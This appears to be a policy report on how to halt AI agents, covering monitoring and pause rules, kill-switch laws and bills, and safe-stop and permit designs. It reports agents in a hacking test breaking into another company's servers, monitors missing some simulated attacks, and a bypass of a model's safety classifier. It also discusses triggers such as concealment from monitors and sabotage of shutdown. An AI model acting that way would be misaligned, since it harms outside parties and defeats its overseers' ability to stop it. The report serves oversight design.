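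This was also a fairly easy case, because the operator cooperated once it knew. A criminal running an open-weight model on private computers would have no reason to cooperate, and no developer could block calls to the model. Only the services under attack, the network companies and whoever owned the computers would be left to stop it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed how its staff respond to alerts. Automated monitors now examine agents' written reasoning and actions during training and testing of its more capable models. If a monitor finds something severe, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

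Under the rule, staff halt the agents when they aren't sure what they are seeing. Without it, they might let the agents run while they investigated, as often happens when stopping requires proof of danger. The railway's Rule 86 similarly treated a missing signal as a danger signal. The halt rule is easier to apply to internal tests, where a needless pause wastes some time and computing power, than to agents that customers rely on.

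OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a page took another 30 minutes, an hour could pass before anyone ordered a pause. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place on Hugging Face's servers to controlling machines across several clusters. An hour's delay would have left time to prevent much of that, if the pause took effect quickly once ordered.

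OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company by workload, agent type or task. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people paged don't respond, and eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems. An automatic halt would save time at night, but it would act on false alarms that a person might have dismissed.

The 30-minute limit only helps if an attack triggers an alert. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. Axios reports weaker results for Anthropic's monitoring, citing the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In tests that ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each, the monitor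 caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

To find out how often people manage to stop harmful AI systems, Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident, using rules Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis, about 970 (roughly 80%) involved no stop.

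Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element depended on the harm:

| Kind of incident | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores | Legal authority. Someone had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it |
| Physical harms, and harms from systems acting autonomously, such as vehicles and robots | The technical capacity to stop the system |

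The second row is a reason to build the kinds of enforcement described above, since a legal power to halt agents is of little use without the capacity to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would require large AI companies to build that capacity and give the US government power to order a shutdown.

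Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. This is compatible with the finding about technical capacity because the two results concern different incidents. A larger share of the incidents with autonomous systems may have ended in a stop, while the main obstacle in the rest was still technical. People may also be more likely to stop a car that has hit something than a biased scoring program, because the car's harm is obvious and there is a machine to switch off.

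The 80% figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because a database of harm contains few cases in which someone halted a system before it did damage. Stopping a system also can't undo some harms. For example, switching off the program that made a deepfake won't remove copies that have already spread.

Using models from two laboratories reduces the risk that one model's quirks will determine the results, but both models can make the same mistake. If a news report doesn't mention that an engineer switched the system off, both will probably record that nobody stopped it, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable. It is even harder to judge from a short report whether someone could have stopped a system, because the report may not mention who held the passwords or where the software was running. The contrast between legal and technical obstacles is plausible,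 but the exact percentages are less certain.

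## Who has the authority to halt AI agents

Every operator on a radio net knows which station may impose silence. A fleet of AI agents assembled from several suppliers has no equivalent, because no company involved has a general right to give orders to the others. A government could order them all to halt their agents, but few laws give any public body that power.

### Seven binding laws among forty instruments

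Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI, looking for three kinds of provision:

- a public authority's power to order a halt;
- a private company's duty to carry one out;
- a requirement to build the ability to halt into the system.

Seven of the forty contain at least one of these in binding form. Only three of the seven apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four are two Chinese measures, a second Korean act and a Californian law on labelling AI content, and they apply to a service or to a customer's use of it. The Californian law, for example, requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output. The developer must do this within 96 hours of learning of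 the change, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

Seven out of forty understates how common binding rules are, because the forty include voluntary standards, company policies and 13 state laws on companion chatbots that deal with much the same problem. Counting those 13 as one reduces the total to 28, of which 16 are national, regional or state measures, including all seven binding ones. The gaps in the seven are more worrying than their number. None fully specifies how companies should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. No law in force covers the servers that agents run on, the processors or the power supply. Someone could also have intervened at the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, but no law in the survey covers that either.

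### The European, Korean and Vietnamese provisions

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build in the button. The company that uses the system chooses the overseer, and no public authority may press the button. The wholesaler's agents would probably not need one, because setting prices and paying invoices are unlikely to count as high-risk.

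Under Article 26(5), a company using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The company must judge the risk itself, usually without being able to inspect the model, and its suspension does not affect other customers.

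Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez classes this as a power over the market and not over running systems, but the Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use, which blurs the distinction. Speed is a bigger problem, because national authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall risky systems but may give them up to 15 working days to act.

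The duty to act can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. The original developer may still run the model, but it is no longer the system's provider and mainly has to cooperate with the new one. At sea, by contrast, a rescue coordination centre can hand control to a coast station because the station is better placed to use it.

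Korea's Article 60, which dates from 2020, comes closer to the power to order SEELONCE MAYDAY, because it lets someone outside the company order a halt before anyone is hurt. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

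However, the science minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency could ask a company to use a function the company never built, and the company might argue that it had good cause to refuse. Since any agency may make the request, none has a clear duty to watch for the danger. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

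Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, while companies that deploy the system must record the incident and report it. State agencies may also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the developer acts.

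Article 12 of Vietnam's law applies only after a serious incident. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, Article 35 lets the state authority demand suspension based only on a risk of serious harm. That power lasts only for a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. The authority will therefore have less power to act early once the period ends, even though the systems will probably be more capable by then.

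### What the developers have promised

The leading developers' safety policies mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Perez points out that none of them commits its company to being able to halt a model already in use.

| Company | What its policy provides for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaying development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about what competitors are doing |
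| Google DeepMind | Withholding a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI | Halting further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk threshold, until the company has specified suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | Describing how to roll back a system or turn off features, and how long each takes to reach every endpoint |

Microsoft's requirement would help anyone planning a halt, because developers must estimate how long the change takes to spread. But they only have to describe the mechanism, not build one.

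A promise to halt development can also leave room for development to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal activities with Astra that lacked stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

These companies can stop their models, as Anthropic did in June and OpenAI did in July, but they haven't publicly committed to doing so in stated circumstances. Without such a commitment, a hospital or bank that depends on a model can't predict when the developer would halt it, and a regulator has no promise to enforce.

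### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

No American law written for AI lets an authority halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would change that. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026.

The bill has not become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. In September, Congress had no timetable for voting on any of the main AI bills (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

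**Who it covers.** Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it meets all of these tests:

- it operates such a technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to others, for example as a hosted service;
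- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. The thresholds could therefore change without a new law.

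**What a company must be able to do.** The Secretary would have to require each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

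**Graded measures.** The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. These include slowing the model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill lists throttling only among the measures for the Secretary to consider. The difference matters because a company that can only switch a model off cannot follow an order to slow it down.

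**What triggers an order.** The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
2. unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
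3. concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Perez objects that the bill responds to a completed incident, not to imminent harm. The wording supports this, but only the second trigger requires anyone to have suffered harm. An agent that hid one action from a monitor would meet the third. The fourth is even broader and, read literally, could include an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which would not justify a national shutdown. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, so most of the protection against overreaction depends on how the Secretary interprets "proportionate".

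A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its operating data (telemetry). It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this by audit, telemetry, inspection or another forensic review. Allied radio procedure, by contrast, only requires a control station to consider making a radio check after a silence. The audit would show whether the company had obeyed, but the agents might still have jobs queued on other companies' computers.

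**Penalties.** A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it concerns an emergency order. A company can appeal, but has to obey the order in the meantime. At the emergency rate, 25 days of defiance could cost a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold a year's revenue from the technology. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be less than 15% of daily revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which might worry a company of that size more than the fine.

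### An order to one company

An emergency order would bind "the covered entity at issue". Suppose the wholesaler's email and pricing agents use one developer's model and its payment agent uses another's. If the Secretary orders the first developer to stop inference, the payment agent keeps running, and the server that the stock agent rented keeps ordering 500 boxes every midnight. The Secretary couldn't order the wholesaler to halt, because it doesn't earn $500 million from AI. The Secretary could order the second developer to stop only if there had been a covered incident involving that company too.

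The bill therefore has no equivalent of a call to ALL STATIONS. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would also have required some operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

As currently written, H.R. 9917 would not affect open-weight models, Lieu acknowledged in an August interview. He said that people can change such a model however they want once a company has released it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out including open-weight models in the alert system later.

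### Whether the bill would have covered the July incident

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Broadband Breakfast reports these facts but does not say whether the exclusion applies.

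OpenAI could have argued that it does, since its agents were still working on the test when they attacked Hugging Face. A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That reply is fairly strong for red-teaming but weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or confine to a controlled environment. A court could decide either way, but the wording gives a company good grounds to contest an order when speed matters most.

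Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the attack involved one of OpenAI's GPT models and a model the company had not released. The bill applies to technology that a company offers to others and earns money from. An unreleased research model would meet neither condition unless the Secretary treated it as part of the same technology as the products on sale.

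The reporting deadline would not have helped much either. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so a report would have been due by 4 August. By 29 July, the company had already shut down the last version of the research models it was looking for. The Secretary could have acted sooner on OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for more than a week.

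Testing does need some exemption, because developers provoke deception and resistance to shutdown in order to study them, and might test less if every result could lead to a federal order. But besides the July attack, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests by early August, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A better exemption would end as soon as the AI acts on a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

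### The export order of June 2026

The American government halted two AI models in 2026, using a power meant for something else. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the government. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

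On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company withdrew both models from everyone, saying in a statement quoted by Roll Call that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

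The government was concerned that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had done this, which let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The government did not disclose a specific national-security finding, publish the directive or state its legal basis. There is a reasonable case for acting before anyone proves harm, because a model that can find and exploit flaws could do serious damage in the meantime. Publishing the details might also have taught attackers how to repeat the bypass.

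Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had a commercial interest in keeping the models available, but outsiders could not properly weigh its arguments because the government had not published the evidence against them.

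By 26 June, the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated it. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

The halt was fast but much broader than the order. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but Anthropic's systems could only distinguish accounts, so the company could not carry out the order without stopping everyone, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. A halt order needs a scope that the recipient's software can recognise, and lawyers drafting one in a hurry may not know what that software can do.

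Lieu's office calls this use of export law awkward and presents the bill as a remedy, but the bill might not have allowed the June halt. A person bypassing a safeguard does not count as the model sabotaging a shutdown or concealing its own actions, and no one had shown any deaths or damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that a model helping an attacker was pursuing an unintended goal, a strained reading of the loss-of-control trigger. The bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend a particular pattern of use would have been more helpful, because Anthropic could perhaps have blocked hacking requests without interrupting everyone else's work. An emergency order to do so would still have needed a covered incident.

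### The case for one authority

A single authority can act faster because nobody has to work out who is in charge. President Trump's early June executive order on AI gave security tasks to five officials, including the Secretaries of Homeland Security, War and the Treasury, without naming a lead. When the government halted Anthropic's models days later, the halt order came through the Commerce Department, and none of the five was involved. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

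Having a single authority also prevents contradictory orders. If a financial regulator told a bank to halt its agents while a cybersecurity agency told it to keep its fraud-detection agents running, the bank would lose time deciding which to obey. A radio net avoids this because only one station directs it at a time.

Perez uses the Conficker worm as an example of what happens when nobody can give orders. The worm, a malicious program that copied itself from computer to computer, started spreading in November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation between antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Halting a fleet of agents from several suppliers could require the same kind of cooperation within hours.

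### The case against one authority

A government could use the power to halt everyone's agents to punish a company or pressure another country. Foreign governments already worry about this. In July, POLITICO cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. A hospital in another country could lose its agents because of an order that its own government had no part in and could not appeal.

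Even an honest authority can make mistakes, and a central authority's mistakes would have wider effects. A central authority would also have to keep working contacts with every developer, deploying company and cloud provider, put their actions in the right order and check that each had stopped. Perez warns that giving one body power over every site concentrates this difficulty in that body, though dividing the power among agencies makes coordination even harder. If an attacker stole the authority's signing key or took its network offline, companies might obey a false order or never receive a genuine one.

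Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Suppose three authorities can each halt the whole fleet. Each has a 1% chance of failing to order a halt when one is necessary and a 1% chance of ordering one when it isn't, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that a necessary halt doesn't happen | Chance of a mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1% | 1% |
| Three authorities, any of which may order a halt | 0.0001% | About 3% |
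| Three authorities, two of which must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

Requiring two authorities to agree looks best in the table, but agreement takes time, and the July attack spread within hours. The authorities' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because in almost every law Perez examined, the evidence comes from the regulated company. Three authorities reading the same mistaken report would probably all reach the same wrong conclusion. A second authority adds much more protection if it can itself inspect the system or question the developer's staff.

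As with proof of authority, the requirement could rise with the size of the halt. Any of several parties could order a short pause alone, but a halt that takes a model away from everyone for weeks would usually justify spending a few hours on a second opinion, particularly if a pause could limit the danger in the meantime.

### Whether delegation solves the problem

Supporters of a single authority could reply that radio nets have one control station at a time and can keep working if they lose it, because another station can take over, as can happen during a distress incident at sea.

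Delegation is easy at sea because the new station needs little more than a transmitter and a good signal. A substitute halting authority would need legal power over the companies, a signing key that their harnesses accept, and staff who know which agents are running. Because all this could not be arranged during an emergency, the authority would have to name its substitute in advance, register the substitute's key with every company and rehearse the handover. Each additional key would also be another that attackers could steal.

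Delegation also works only if the first authority can still delegate. If the rescue coordination centre suddenly loses power, the coast station involved can still impose silence, because Article 32 already gives it that right. Much of maritime radio's resilience therefore comes from dividing this authority in advance, and a central authority for halting AI agents would need a similar division.

Abuse is harder to fix by appointing a substitute. A rescue centre gains little by silencing a radio channel for no reason, and crews listening in can usually hear whether there is a rescue. But a government might gain a great deal by halting a company's models, and it can keep its evidence secret. A substitute appointed by the same government would probably issue the same order.

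Perez proposes a law requiring whoever controls each part of an agent system to maintain the ability to stop it. In an emergency, the oversight agency could order computing providers, model hosts and the companies running the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt specified activity. The agency would have to give reasons, and the companies affected could seek prompt review.

The government's authority to halt AI agents would work better if a second body, with its own access to the evidence, had to approve any halt lasting more than a few days. In June, this rule would still have let the government act on the first day, but someone outside the Commerce Department would have examined its evidence long before 1 July. Companies should also remain free to halt their own agents without permission, as ships are free to stop transmitting when they hear a distress call.

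## Exceptions during a halt and the automatic return to it

Radio silence stops only a warship's transmitter, while its engines, steering and lookouts keep working. A halt order stops an agent's whole job, and some jobs do harm if they stop partway, as when the pricing agent left its absurd prices online. People who halt agents therefore need a way to let certain work finish, although every exception also gives a faulty agent a chance to act.

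### Machines that cannot simply be switched off

Interrupting a radio message seldom matters. Under the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's procedure, an operator who gives way to a more urgent call later resumes the message where it broke off.

A chemical plant is harder to stop safely. A running process controls heat, pressure and reactive materials, and Perez explains that an abrupt stop can let them escape all at once, in a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. If someone cut all the power to a reactor, for example, the cooling pump might stop along with the feed while the chemicals already inside went on reacting. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order until it reaches a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. Even when a federal court halts a workplace operation that puts people in imminent danger, American law lets the operators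 shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial equipment, describes roughly like this:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the machine stops however it can.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

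According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm in a category 0 stop may leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. If the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil, the oil could spill. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it stands still.

According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on an assessment of the machine's risks. Category 2 isn't allowed when there is danger, presumably because a single fault could restart a machine that is standing still with its power on. wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

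Halts on agents can be sorted the same way. Killing the harness in the middle of a step is a category 0 stop. This is the quickest method, but it may leave a payment half made, and the agent usually loses its place. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that machines also need a reset to their initial state after a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the harness would bring the work to a safe state and then withdraw the agent's credentials. If the harness only stops calling the model and leaves all the logins working, the halt is a category 2 stop, even if the manager's screen shows every agent as stopped.

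Category 1 probably suits most ordinary faults, but it gives the agent more time to act. When agents are breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, someone should cut them off at once rather than allow extra minutes for an orderly shutdown. In milder cases, the harness should carry out the closing steps itself instead of asking the model to. The agent should then lose its credentials after a set time, whether or not the work has reached a safe state.

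### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

Shutting down one part of a system can remove something that another part relies on. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer had set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two of the cars. The locomotives' air brakes also held the train. They needed a compressor, and the lead locomotive was still running and supplying the air.

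Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train. The engineer tested them but left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the hand brakes seemed to be enough. In fact, the train needed at least 17 hand brakes and perhaps as many as 26.

Soon after the engineer left, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The railway sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives. The foreman and the firefighters discussed the train's condition with a traffic controller, then went home.

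With no locomotive running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The cars had automatic brakes that should apply when the pressure drops, but the leak was too gradual to trigger them. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the train started to move about 59 minutes after everyone had left. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

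The investigators found 18 causes and contributing factors, including a poor engine repair and weak supervision, so the shutdown was only one of many, but it is still a useful warning for anyone planning a halt. The firefighters dealt correctly with the fire, but nobody at the scene realised that the engine was also helping to hold the train. A manager could make the same mistake by halting an agent that, among other duties, tops up a cold store's prepaid electricity account. The store would stay cold until the credit ran out, perhaps on a Sunday, when staff might be away.

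As with the faulty brake test, a company that rehearses a halt but leaves one agent running won't learn what happens when that agent also stops. The train also looked safe because it stood still for nearly an hour, so someone should keep watching a halted system after it appears to have settled.

### Half-finished payments and scheduled tasks

Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent has just told the bank to pay $8,000 when the halt arrives, and the bank's answer never reaches it. The payment may or may not have gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how to control agents on long tasks, lists the conditions under which trying again is safe:

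- there is evidence that the first attempt had no effect;
- repeating the action changes nothing, as when an agent sets a price to $20 twice;
- the receiver recognises duplicates and discards them.

A second payment of $8,000 fails the middle test, so the manager needs either the bank's records or a reference number that lets the bank spot the repeat.

Another possibility is to undo the unfinished work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes logging everything an agent does and pairing each action with one that reverses it. If a task fails beyond repair, software reverses the logged actions, starting with the latest. If an agent had reserved 500 boxes, paid a deposit and booked a lorry, the software would cancel the lorry, reclaim the deposit and release the boxes.

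A reversal can fail, though. For example, the supplier may keep the deposit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar rollback, but only for actions that have a reversing action. Reversals also need working access to the accounts involved, so a rollback during a halt is an exception to the halt.

Few agent designs can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the bad steps from an agent's conversation and continuing from there does not undo file changes or requests already sent. It may not clear the model's own working data either. In 25 of 63 audited cases,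 data left on the model's server from an abandoned step changed a later protected decision.

Delaying an irreversible action is easier than repairing its effects. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews work in which holding outside actions in a buffer until software had checked them reduced irreversible mistakes. Perez wants the law to require a similar delay for certain risky actions, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it or a deleted file stays recoverable for a while. If the wholesaler held every payment for ten minutes, a manager who ordered a halt at 10:00 could still cancel any payment made since 9:50. The hold would also slow every legitimate payment, so it makes more sense for large sums than small refunds.

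Scheduled tasks, such as the stock agent's order for 500 boxes every midnight, need cancelling one by one. Closing the agent's accounts first can make this harder. If the supplier accepts cancellations only from the account that placed the order, staff must still be able to log in to that account after the agent is locked out.

Open approval requests are easy to overlook during a halt. Suppose the payment agent asks for approval at 9:58, the manager orders the halt at 10:00, and a colleague who hasn't heard about it clicks "approve" at 10:03. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a stop withdraw every open request and that nothing new start afterwards. Checking for a stop once per step requires fewer checks than checking before every tool start and every new request, but it can let a tool start after the stop, which the more frequent checks prevent.

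The same work records two faults. When a stop closed an approval request, the model received the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied the request. An agent that took the message literally might abandon a legitimate payment once the halt was over. In another case, the program stopped correctly but crashed on exit and skipped the routines meant to run at the end of a session. An engineer who had put clean-up steps in those routines would get a category 0 stop instead of the expected category 1.

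### A permit system with three states

The allied manual lets a station break radio silence when it has authority and a reason within its orders. Under the British Army's rule, the station then returns to silence automatically. The permit system proposed here is original to this report but based on those two rules. It adds a time limit and a separate approver, neither of which the radio rules require.

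A permit has five entries:

- the agent that may act;
- the action, in terms precise enough for software to check;
- the reason;
- the person or system that approved it;
- the time at which it expires.

The agent is always in one of three states: running, halted, or acting under a permit. Of the six possible changes between these states, the system allows five.

| From | To | What causes the change |
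|---|---|---|
| Running | Halted | A halt order, or a lease that runs out |
| Running | Acting under permit | Not allowed, because a running agent needs no permit |
| Halted | Acting under permit | The harness receives a valid permit for that agent |
| Acting under permit | Halted | The action succeeds or fails, the time runs out, the approver withdraws the permit, or the agent attempts anything else |
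| Halted | Running | An order that lifts the halt |
| Acting under permit | Running | An order that lifts the halt, which also cancels the permit |

When an agent's permit ends, the agent halts again without a new order, which matters because the manager who granted the permit may be busy then. The opposite default, in which a paused agent resumes when a timer runs out, is sensible when the agent is waiting for a busy server. In an emergency, agents with that default would resume work because nobody had decided whether they should.

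Progent, a system covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, is closer to what a halt needs because it narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them.

When a permit expires, the harness should block new steps but let any step in progress finish, since cutting it off could create another half-finished payment. The permit should restore only the access the action requires. An agent that has to cancel a payment, for example, needs the bank login for a few minutes but not the company's email.

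Each permit should work only once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a test in which an agent paused for approval before using a tool. The first approval made the tool run once, as intended. A second approval, with a changed decision, made it run again with the old value. In a related test, an extra approval had no effect, so the risk depends on how the software handles extra approvals. If each permit has a serial number, the bank or other service that receives the request can refuse a number it has already received.

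### One delivery among forty halted agents

In this invented example, a medicines supplier runs 40 agents, and Priya is the duty manager. The times, temperatures and quantities are also invented.

| Time | What happens | Agents acting under permit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An ordering agent starts changing hospitals' orders for no apparent reason. Priya halts all 40 agents. | 0 |
| 14:02 | The last of the 40 harnesses confirms that its agent has stopped. | 0 |
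| 14:05 | A driver phones from a hospital's loading bay. The van's refrigeration has failed, and the vaccine on board will be too warm to use by 15:00. The hospital won't open the bay without a release notice, and only the delivery agent has the login to send one. | 0 |
| 14:08 | Priya grants the delivery agent a permit to send and confirm one release notice for this consignment, until 14:20. The temperature agent gets a permit to answer one question about the same consignment, also until 14:20. | 2 |
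| 14:09 | The delivery agent asks for the van's temperature record, which has to go with the notice. | 2 |
| 14:10 | The temperature agent sends the record, which shows 6 °C, and is halted again. | 1 |
| 14:12 | The delivery agent sends the notice and waits for the hospital. | 1 |
| 14:20 | The permit expires, and the delivery agent is halted again. | 0 |
| 14:22 | The hospital's system asks the delivery agent to confirm the number of doses. The harness stores the message and alerts Priya. | 0 |
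| 14:26 | Priya checks the number with the driver and grants a new permit to confirm it, until 14:50. | 1 |
| 14:27 | The delivery agent sends the confirmation. | 1 |
| 14:28 | The hospital accepts it and opens the bay. The action is complete, so the delivery agent is halted again, 22 minutes early. | 0 |
| 14:40 | The vaccine is in the hospital's refrigerator. All 40 agents are still halted. | 0 |

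The temperature agent's answer is what the British Army would call a necessary reply. Army operators can decide which replies are necessary, but Priya named the agent and the question in advance. The temperature agent might have needed figures from a sensor agent, which might have needed a maintenance agent to restart a sensor. If permission passed automatically to every agent whose help was useful, one delivery could bring a large part of the fleet out of the halt. Under Priya's limit, any further request would have gone back to her.

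The first permit expired too early because Priya had allowed time for sending the notice but not for the hospital's question. This caused a delay of about five minutes. If she had been away from her desk for an hour, the automatic return to the halt would have caused the vaccine to spoil, which is a disadvantage of putting a time limit on a break. The British rule sets no time limit and would have let the exchange finish, but it could also have let an agent keep its permission all afternoon while waiting for a reply that never came.

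Priya could have set the first expiry at 14:55 with little extra risk, since the permit covered only one notice and its confirmation. The length of a permit matters much more when the action is broad. If she had let the agent "do whatever is needed to complete the delivery", each extra minute would have given it more chances to do something she hadn't foreseen. A warning from the harness at 14:17 would also have helped.

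The second permit covered only the confirmation. The hospital already had the first notice, so sending another could have registered the delivery twice. No agent would have needed a permit if a member of staff had been able to send the notice. When companies rehearse a halt, they should look for tasks that staff can't do themselves and give someone the necessary login.

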